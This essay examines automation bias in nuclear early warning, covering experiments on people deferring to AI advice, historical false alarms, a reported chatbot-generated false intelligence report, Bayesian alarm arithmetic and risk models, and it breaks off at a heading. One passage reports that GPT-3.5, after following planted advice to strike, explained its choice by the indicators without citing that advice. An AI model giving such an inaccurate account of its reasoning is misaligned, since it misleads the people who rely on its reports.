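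Past false alarms fit this pattern, although there are too few to prove it. On 3 June 1980, a fault showed false missiles on American screens and put bomber crews on alert. When the same fault recurred three days later, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. Stanislav Petrov distrusted Oko in 1983 partly because it was new. An officer who had used a filtered warning system for ten years without seeing it make a serious mistake would not have that reason to doubt it, and might find it harder to dismiss five missiles on the screen.

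## Do people overrule a machine that is confident and wrong?

In the experiment that most resembles a false nuclear alarm, most people overruled the machine. But when the machine had a perfect record, nearly a third followed its advice and launched a nuclear strike. They showed automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. This bias could lead a warning officer to report an attack that is not happening. People can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice although it is more reliable than their own judgement, and this could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack.

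### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, advised by the psychologist Steven Sloman and the political scientist Reid Pauly, describes an experiment in which 113 people took charge of American nuclear weapons in five imaginary crises with North Korea. In each crisis, participants had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

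Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had chosen its content. For one group, the supposed AI was right in all four practice crises. For the other, it made one obvious mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

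| Group | Participants | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| AI right in all four practice crises | 35 | 11 (31.4%) |
| AI wrong in one practice crisis | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |

Tao's summary gives only percentages, but no other split of 113 people fits them. Because the groups are so small, the true share for people whose AI had a perfect record could be between about 19% and 48%.

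Participants tended to strike once they put the chance of a North Korean launch above about 61%, and the AI's estimate was only slightly higher, at 67%. Suppose someone would have estimated 20% from the indicators alone, and takes a weighted average of that and the AI's estimate. To get past 61%, they would have to give the AI about 87% of the weight, leaving little room for their own judgement. If the AI had estimated 99%, a weight of about 52% would have been enough. A classifier can be that confident about an object unlike anything in its training data, so an officer who trusted the software only slightly more than their own reading could end up believing it.

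One visible mistake by the adviser reduced the share of participants who struck by more than two-thirds. This drop is surprisingly large because one mistake lowers the adviser's estimated reliability only modestly. A common way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives about 83% for an adviser with four correct answers out of four and about 67% for one with three out of four.

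The distrust helped because the AI was wrong again in the same way. Tao did not test a case in which the AI correctly warned of a danger that the indicators failed to show, so the experiment can't distinguish people who had learned to check the AI from people who had started ignoring it.

The study has other limits, most of which Tao acknowledges. Of the participants, 68% reported no relevant expertise and only 9% had links to the military. Only one crisis tested whether they would overrule the AI. No group had a human adviser, so people might have followed an equally confident general just as often.

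Participants also had to decide whether to strike first based on a forecast, whereas a warning officer judges whether missiles are already in flight and reports the answer to others. The AI worked from the same 25 indicators that participants could read. A real system would process far more data than an officer could check, which makes deferring to it more reasonable and its errors harder to notice.

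Tao thinks the effect could be larger or smaller in a real crisis. Higher stakes should make people more careful, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure tend to increase automation bias, and an officer might have years of good experience with the software instead of four practice rounds.

A second AI might not catch the first one's mistake. Tao ran the same crises ten times in each condition with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Without advice, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With advice from the AI that had a perfect record, GPT-3.5 struck nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation described the indicators themselves as alarming and did not cite the advice. An officer who read only that explanation would have thought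 two systems had independently reached the same conclusion.

### Friend or enemy aircraft?

Unlike Tao's experiment, larger ones have included a human adviser. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

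People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But the top of their scale contains few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

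Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each person judged ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

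The cadets were less likely than the public to adopt the AI's wrong answers. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time when the AI gave wrong advice, and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The uncertainty ranges, 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, do not overlap. The paper's raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are about half as large, apparently because their totals also include rounds in which the advice was right.

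Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, although they could not test this. One of their results counts against part of the explanation, because people with more background in AI were not measurably less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences.

Skill at the task may also explain why the groups differed. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

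The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report it in 45% of rounds for the public and 44% for the cadets, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. They counted a round as aversion if the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer. Their analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them).

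If so, the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was already right would have had no reason to switch, but would still count as having rejected good advice. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower. The researchers warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The source of the advice, AI or human, made no measurable difference to how often cadets changed their answers. But they switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the source had been tested extensively. Trusting a well-tested source is sensible in general, but it offers little protection against a rare error in a missile-warning system, because that software will also have been tested extensively.

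Rarer errors may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Tao's result fits this pattern.

The aircraft experiment covered only the error of acting on bad advice. It could not test whether people would overlook something because the machine had failed to flag it, which is the error to expect if a filter removed a real missile's track.

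### Soldiers who preferred a human source

Israeli military personnel showed the opposite tendency in two experiments described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), where 2,015 of them made decisions about strikes with a replica of an AI targeting system. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract, which reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

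In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

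The experiments are the strongest evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to a machine. But they compared trust in two sources and did not measure how often people accept a wrong answer. A soldier may trust an AI less than a human colleague and still trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The extra information may have had its effect by helping participants judge the recommendation, or simply by making the recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or very demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely.

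Evidence from actual combat is disputed. Reports suggested that many operators of Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision about trust before any operator looked at a target.

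Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre placed participants in realistic combat simulations and recorded their choices about lethal force, instead of relying only on surveys. They concluded that people may sometimes give no weight to data from an AI system.

People's existing beliefs may explain why they follow a machine in one case and ignore it in another. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI advice. Participants accepted the advice when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it did not. Group decisions often depended more on who spoke confidently than on the data. The workshop was a discussion exercise rather than a controlled experiment, so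 it supports this explanation but does not measure the strength of the effect.

### A president in virtual reality

Surveys cannot reproduce the pressure of an incoming attack, so Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to come closer with a virtual-reality simulation. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's nuclear authentication codes. The player is president and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before an incoming strike destroys them. According to Princeton SGS, the university programme that helped develop the simulation, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

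Weiner and Kütt wanted to learn which kinds of retaliation people would consider, and what information and advice would matter to them. American policy assumes that a president would weigh the options rationally. Weiner (2024) said in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* that the results cast doubt on that kind of assumption. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed.

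The simulation is better evidence about pressure than about automation bias, which it was not designed to measure. A president may launch because the alarm seems real or because the whole situation seems to require a response.

The options people are shown can also influence their decision. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes research in which many people chose not to launch when that was listed as an option. When it wasn't listed, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they felt deeply uneasy about it. Software that listed only ways to strike back could therefore make a launch more likely without making anyone more certain that the attack was real.

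### Mistakes outside the laboratory

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly rejected its output. Others cite the case as an example of too much trust in a computer, because crew members believed a display that marked the plane as a threat.

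The Navy's investigation fits the first interpretation better. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported it descending towards them. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack from the air. Some may have trusted a label on the screen, but the label was the result of a colleague's mistake, and the ship had sensor data that could have corrected it. The error was discovered only after the missiles had hit.

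The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a clearer case of overtrust, and closer to a false missile alarm. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

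Nobody caught either mistake in time, and investigators later had to reconstruct what had happened. The crews had little time to check because a missile might have been heading for them. Commands accept more false alarms in theatre warning because taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm, but that reasoning does not apply when the response is to open fire.

In the most recent case, officials found the error before anyone was hurt. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

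Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

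The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which commands American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required several more steps, starting with a boarding and a violent Chinese response. The incident is good evidence that a false report can set off a military operation, but weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

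It also concerned intelligence analysis, not early warning. Officials could check the original material to find out what supported the claim about the cargo. A missile-warning crew would have only a few minutes to do the same, and might see a classifier's score without the evidence behind it.

The analyst probably showed automation bias, but the officers who acted on the report may not have. The report looked like any other intelligence report, so they may not have known that its central claim came from a chatbot. If they didn't know, being wary of AI, as the Israeli soldiers were, could not have helped them. The test scenario on NORAD's screens in 1979 also looked real, and in both cases people found the mistake by checking the underlying data.

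### When people trust too much and when too little

People seem most likely to follow a wrong machine when it has a good record and its output is hard to check. The Patriot accidents suggest that procedures can also lead people to follow a wrong machine, by making its answer the default. People are more likely to reject a machine's advice when they have seen the machine fail, when the advice contradicts what they believe, or when following it could kill many people. The research does not show that people generally trust machines too much or too little.

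None of these experiments tested serving missile-warning officers, for whom several of these conditions would apply at the same time. The software's good record and the lack of time to check it would encourage an officer to accept a false alarm. The enormous stakes and the belief that nobody has a reason to attack would encourage doubt.

That belief is much weaker in a crisis. If Pogrebna and Paul are right that people accept advice supporting their existing views, an officer who already fears an attack will find a false alarm more believable. The crew of the Vincennes made their mistake in the middle of a battle. Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm despite very bad relations with Washington, but he already distrusted his new system. People are probably most likely to accept a false alarm that arrives during a crisis, from software that has been right for years.

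Officers would be most likely to dismiss a correct warning of an attack if it came in calm times, soon after the same software had raised a false alarm. Both the calm and the recent failure would give them reason to reject it.

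## Do rarer false alarms make nuclear war by mistake less likely?

Rarer false alarms reduce the risk of nuclear war by mistake, unless people become so much more likely to believe the remaining ones that the gain disappears. It would be rational to trust each alarm somewhat more, but nobody has measured how much more a warning crew or a president would trust it. Published models of accidental war rely on assumptions about how leaders would respond.

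### How much should anyone believe an alarm?

Bayes' rule, applied to alarms, divides the number of real alarms by the number of all alarms. If there are *a* attacks a year, each of which sets off an alarm, and *f* false alarms a year, the probability that an alarm is real is:

*a* / (*a* + *f*)

Nobody knows the attack rate, *a*, so the middle column of the table assumes one attack a century. The right-hand column multiplies that rate by fifteen to show the possible effect of a crisis. The factor comes from *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), which compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette and estimated one pull of the trigger every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and one a year during it.

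| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real, at one attack a century | The same, with attacks 15 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 20 a year | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 2 a year | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 a decade | 9% | 60% |

An officer who gets 20 false alarms a year can treat the next alarm as almost certainly false. If false alarms come once a decade, the officer should take the next alarm far more seriously, and in a severe crisis should think it more likely real than not. Each false alarm is therefore more dangerous when the system produces fewer of them.

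Which row applies depends on what counts as an alarm. By the same arithmetic, each of the 78 American conferences on possible threats in 1979 had about a 0.01% chance of concerning a real attack, and each of the two threat assessment conferences had about a 0.5% chance.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives a general condition for trusting alerts about rare targets. The expected number of false alerts must be well below the expected number of true ones, so it is not enough for false alerts to be unlikely. If one attack were expected per century, a warning system would have to average several centuries between false alarms before anyone could trust an alarm without other evidence.

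All these percentages depend on the assumed attack rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. No nuclear missile attack has occurred in the 66 years since Thule's radar detected the Moon. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a rate of up to one attack every 22 years. With one false alarm a decade, an alarm would then be 31% likely to be real instead of 9%, while a rate of one attack every thousand years would make it 1% likely. The uncertainty hardly matters with 20 false alarms a year, because an alarm would be only 0.2% likely to be real even at the highest of these attack rates.

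A second sensor changes the probability that an alarm is real much more than the false-alarm rate does. The hypothetical radar described earlier detects 99% of attacks and mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack. If the satellite system gives one false alarm a decade and its alarm is 9% likely to be real, a matching radar report raises that probability to 99%, and a clear radar screen lowers it to 0.1%. With 20 false alarms a year, a matching radar report would raise the probability only to 33%. These figures again assume that the two sensors err independently.

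### How a crisis lowers the evidence required

Tension can also reduce the sensor evidence that a warning crew needs. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Blair's account of Cold War practice at NORAD. Its staff gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a single false alarm from either the satellites or the radars could be enough for that warning.

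NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack. According to Blair, NORAD staff would treat an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Russian procedures appear to have been somewhat similar. Russia could issue a warning on radar data alone, although the radars then had to meet stricter criteria.

Asking for less evidence when an attack is more likely is consistent with Bayes' rule. The danger is that one mistake in the intelligence affects every later alarm. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 shows how such a mistake can spread before anyone checks it.

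Current American rules for launching may be stricter. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) says that the United States can launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars detect the attack. That does not necessarily contradict Blair, who was describing how confident NORAD would be in a warning, not what would permit a launch. The rules may also have changed since the Cold War.

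### When a fivefold cut achieves nothing

The acceptance rate is the probability that people treat a given false alarm as real. It links the number of false alarms to the number of mistakes:

mistaken acceptances per year = false alarms per year × acceptance rate

Suppose there are 20 false alarms a year and people accept one in 10,000 as real. They would make this mistake once every 500 years on average. If engineers cut the false alarms to four a year but people then accept one in 2,000, the average is still one mistake every 500 years. An 80% cut leaves a fifth of the alarms, so a fivefold rise in the acceptance rate cancels it. A doubling would cancel a 50% cut, and a hundredfold rise would cancel a 99% cut.

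In Tao's crisis experiment, an AI adviser with a perfect record multiplied the share of participants who launched a strike by about 3.6 (31.4% against 8.8%). If the acceptance rate rose by the same factor after an 80% cut in false alarms, mistaken acceptances would fall by only about 29%.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The Space Force's 80% refers to false tracks, not to false alarms of an attack. The experiment compared advice with no advice and did not test whether people accept more alarms when alarms become rarer. The groups were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 12. Across that range, the calculation gives anything from a 78% fall in mistakes to more than twice as many.

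Another possibility is that people accept alarms with a probability equal to the chance that the alarm is real, a pattern called probability matching that some psychologists have observed. If there were 20 false alarms a year and each alarm had a 0.05% chance of being real, people would mistakenly accept about one a century. If there were one false alarm a decade and each alarm had a 9% chance of being real, they would mistakenly accept one every 110 years. Removing 99.5% of the false alarms would therefore prevent only 9% of the mistakes.

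Commanders would more likely demand strong evidence before accepting any alarm. Suppose they accept only alarms that are at least 95% likely to be real. In the example with the satellite and the radar, they would reject every satellite alarm that the radar had not confirmed, at either false-alarm rate. They would accept confirmed alarms if the satellite raised one false alarm a decade, but not if it raised 20 a year, because confirmed alarms would then be only 33% likely to be real.

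Commanders would then accept a false alarm about once in 10,000 years with the better system and never with the worse one. But with the worse system, they would also dismiss a real attack that both sensors had detected. Governments improve warning systems partly so that commanders will be more likely to accept their alarms.

To give the risk of war, the formula must also include the probability that accepting a false alarm leads to a launch before somebody finds out that it is false. Changes to launch policy affect this factor, while changes to classifiers mainly affect the number of false alarms and the acceptance rate.

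### What the risk models estimate

False alarms at NORAD prompted the first detailed public models. *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985) modelled the missile-warning system after six false alarms between 1978 and 1980. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) compared four American policies, from launching on warning to waiting until warheads had landed. For each policy, it set out to calculate the chance of an accidental strike and the chance that the United States would be unable to respond to a real attack. A warning crew faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, but here it applies to a whole nuclear force.

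In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD's data on false alarms that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, about half of all lengthy crises would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

If such alarms arrive at random, a 50% chance of at least one during a crisis means an average of 0.69 alarms per crisis. Cutting them by 80% would reduce the average to 0.14 and the chance of at least one to about 13%. So in this type of model, a better classifier would help a great deal, provided people responded to each alarm as before. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur. If there is one every 50 years, a 50% chance per crisis works out to roughly a 1% chance each year of such an alarm during a crisis.

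In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to coincide for a system to fail. A launch requires a false alarm, a decision to bring it to the country's leader, and the leader's decision to respond. Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from a range.

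Barrett and colleagues used American figures on alarms from 1977 to 1983. Each year there were between 43 and 255 conferences on possible threats, and either none or two threat assessment conferences. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a similar rate of nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week. Barrett and colleagues took one crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, based on Hellman's count, which included only the Cuban missile crisis. Their upper limit was three in 50 years, and they assumed each crisis would last between 13 and 30 days.

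They had almost no evidence about how a leader would decide. For a crisis, they treated every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods, they used a range that averages 33%, based on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch.

The table shows their median estimates of the annual probability of a mistaken launch. The middle column includes false alarms in calm periods. The right-hand column assumes that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis.

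| Policy | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country keeps missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries do so | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries do so | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These numbers are very uncertain. With no change in policy and launches possible at any time, 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 7% a year, with a mean of 2%. If the true figure had been 2% a year since 1975, the start of the period Barrett and colleagues modelled, the chance of reaching 2026 without a mistaken launch would have been about 36%. The absence of such a launch is therefore compatible with the 2% estimate, but equally with a much lower one. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* takes the more reassuring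 view that none of the false alarms it discusses posed a large danger of accidental war.

### Why fewer alarms helped less than expected in one model

Barrett and colleagues also tested lower false-alarm rates, and the estimated risk of war fell proportionally less than the number of alarms. This difference came from the way they estimated a missing number, so it isn't evidence that people become more willing to accept alarms when alarms are rare.

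They needed the probability that officers would bring a false alarm to the leader after a threat assessment conference. No American conference had ever led to this, so they estimated the probability from the number of conferences held. After *n* conferences without escalation, their method gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). The longer the record of conferences without escalation, the stronger the evidence that escalation is unlikely.

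In a simplified calculation with the American figures, six conferences every seven years for 37 years gives a total of about 32, and an estimated escalation probability of 3% per conference. If conferences had been a fifth as frequent, there would have been about six, and the estimate would be 12%. The expected number of escalations a year would then be only about 19% lower, despite 80% fewer conferences.

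The comparison is between two possible histories, and false alarms were always rarer in one of them. A filter installed today would not change how many conferences have already taken place. In the same model, an 80% cut in future conferences would reduce this part of the risk by 80% if people's behaviour stayed the same. Barrett and colleagues did not test whether behaviour would change, since they did not make a leader's willingness to launch depend on how rare alarms had become.

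Better data could show whether some of the other assumptions are right. NORAD apparently stopped releasing its conference figures in the mid-1980s, so the rates in the model were 30 years old when Barrett and colleagues used them. They had no comparable Russian series, so they treated the Russian system as equivalent to the American one. They also assumed that the time officers take to resolve an alarm follows a particular pattern, but they didn't have enough records to check this.

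Later work has broadened the models more than it has filled these gaps. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers 14 scenarios, including false alarms. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are promising but hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considers how smaller wars could draw in great powers. It suggests that autonomous weapons that misidentify targets would raise the risk of escalation, though perhaps only slightly. If so, AI could lead to more crises, during which people are more likely to believe false alarms.

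### Better classifiers, or no launch on warning?

Supporters of machine learning in early warning expect it to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out this case, although it raises doubts about automation elsewhere in nuclear forces. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer occasions for a mistaken launch. A surprise attack would also be less tempting, because it would be less likely to go undetected and succeed.

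Better software could also give officers more time. Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers take about three and a half minutes on average to resolve a possible threat, with many alarms taking less time and a few much longer. Under the distribution they assumed, the share of alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average resolution time.

For an apparent attack by land-based missiles, their middle estimate was that American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide using evidence from one kind of sensor. Only 0.3% of false alarms would still be unresolved by then. For submarine missiles, the estimate was 3.25 minutes, and 40% would be unresolved. If software halved the average time officers needed to resolve an alarm, that 40% would fall to 16%. Halving this time has the same effect in the formula as doubling the time available, so a tool that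 quickly explained an alarm could be more useful than one that removed routine false tracks.

Critics reply that better information does not guarantee better judgement. Writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could contribute to nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike, by giving leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis, some of it false or out of context. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official sees possible preparations for an attack. Russian radar crews misread the Norwegian rocket in a similar way.

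Slovic and Lin support their argument with an experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

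Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the one that would kill two million fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike. Participants saw explicit casualty figures throughout, which supports the claim that accurate facts are not enough. But the experiment involved no AI, no incoming missiles and no doubt about the facts, so it provides evidence about whether people would order a nuclear strike but little about whether they would recognise a false alarm.

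A more direct objection to relying on classifiers is that one that worked well in peacetime could be least reliable in a crisis, when people are readiest to believe an alarm. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. If leaders would never act on a false alarm in peacetime, removing all the peacetime false alarms would not reduce the risk of a mistaken launch.

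Others think the main danger is launch on warning itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping missiles ready for rapid launch significantly raises the risk of a mistaken attack and adds no appreciable security. If a president could not launch before the warheads were due to land, he or she would learn that an alarm was false when nothing exploded. Odom's colleagues used that test in 1979, when a predicted impact off Oregon did not happen. The test works whatever caused the alarm and however much people trusted the software.

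Barrett and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Their median estimate of the risk fell by two-thirds when both countries moved submarines away from the coast. Their finding on lower alert levels is weaker evidence, because they assumed that a country on lowered alert would never launch in response to a false alarm. Under that assumption, lowering alert half the time was bound to remove about half the risk.

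Chambers and colleagues would keep launch on warning because ending it would make silos a more tempting target. Ending it could also create a new danger. A country that had taken its missiles off alert might put them back on alert in a crisis, and its rival could mistake that for preparation to strike. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), which published the model, says researchers should examine how its two options affect the risk of deliberate nuclear war before anyone adopts them. On a related point, Podvig (2025) thinks analysts can judge the danger of past accidents only in the context of a country's doctrine, operations and command system.

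Policy probably affects the risk of a launch caused by a false alarm more than better classification of alarms does. Longer decision times help even if people trust their machines too much, whereas the benefit of a filter depends on how often people believe the false alarms that remain, which nobody has measured. Governments can do both. As long as the United States and Russia keep the option to launch on warning, a filter that removes false alarms without hiding real missiles should still reduce the risk, unless people become so much more likely to believe the remaining false alarms that this cancels the gain.

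### Does better warning encourage faster launches?

A better classifier could raise the risk of mistaken war, even if it worked well in tests, because a government that trusts its warning system might rely on it to respond faster. A country that waits until warheads have landed runs almost no risk of retaliating against a false alarm. If it switches to launch on warning, it takes on some risk however good the software is.

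China seems to fit this pattern. It could not launch on warning while it lacked satellites and radars that could detect an attack in time. It now has both, along with the rudimentary launch-on-warning posture that Logan and Saunders describe. If Chinese military writers see false alarms mainly as an engineering problem, as Richter and Tom found, they may think a better classifier removes the main objection to a faster response.

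But the order of events does not show that better sensors caused the change. Chinese leaders may have wanted the option first, because they feared losing their missiles in a first strike, and then bought the satellites and radars to make it possible.

The Cold War also suggests that governments do not wait for reliable warning before preparing to launch quickly. The United States kept its option to launch on warning after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If Blair was right about 1983, the Soviet Union was ready to retaliate quickly even though its satellite system was so new that Petrov distrusted it. Both governments seem to have worried more about losing their forces than about the accuracy of their alarms.

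China's case is therefore good evidence that a country needs a working warning system before it can launch on warning, but weak evidence that removing more false tracks would make it launch faster. The evidence would be stronger if a country had shortened its launch procedures after its false-alarm rate fell, but governments keep the details of both secret.

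## How should the warning display and procedure be designed?

A good warning display makes officers more likely to reject a false alarm without making them more likely to dismiss a real attack. Many designs only change how often people agree with the machine, so people accept more of both its true and false alarms, or fewer of both.

Extra checks also take time. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their confidence report, so a 30-second check uses about a sixth of that time.

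### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has several levels instead of being either on or off. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested such alarms on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm flagged 68 of every 100 containers as possibly faulty. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one, based only on the alarm.

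| Alarm | Level | Share of alerts that were real faults | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | High | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Low | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | High | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Middle | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Low | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alarms made fewer unnecessary repairs than those with the on/off alarm, but they missed about as many real faults. Students with the three-level alarm repaired only one of the 34 containers at the lowest level, although about six of those were faulty.

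An on/off alarm with a high threshold may work better still. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared this kind of alarm with graded alarms. People using the on/off alarm missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself failed to detect more of them. They probably took it more seriously when it sounded.

This result favours filtering, but it comes from tasks in which faults are common. In the 2014 experiment, 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, so students could learn from practice how often each level meant a fault. A missile-warning crew cannot learn from practice how often each level means an attack.

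American warning teams already report their confidence as none, medium or high, but people assign those ratings. Crews could read a grade assigned by a classifier in almost no time. The main drawback is that they might learn to ignore low grades, and an attack that began with jamming might get one. High grades can also be wrong. In 1983, the Soviet system gave a false alarm its highest reliability rating.

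### Confidence scores

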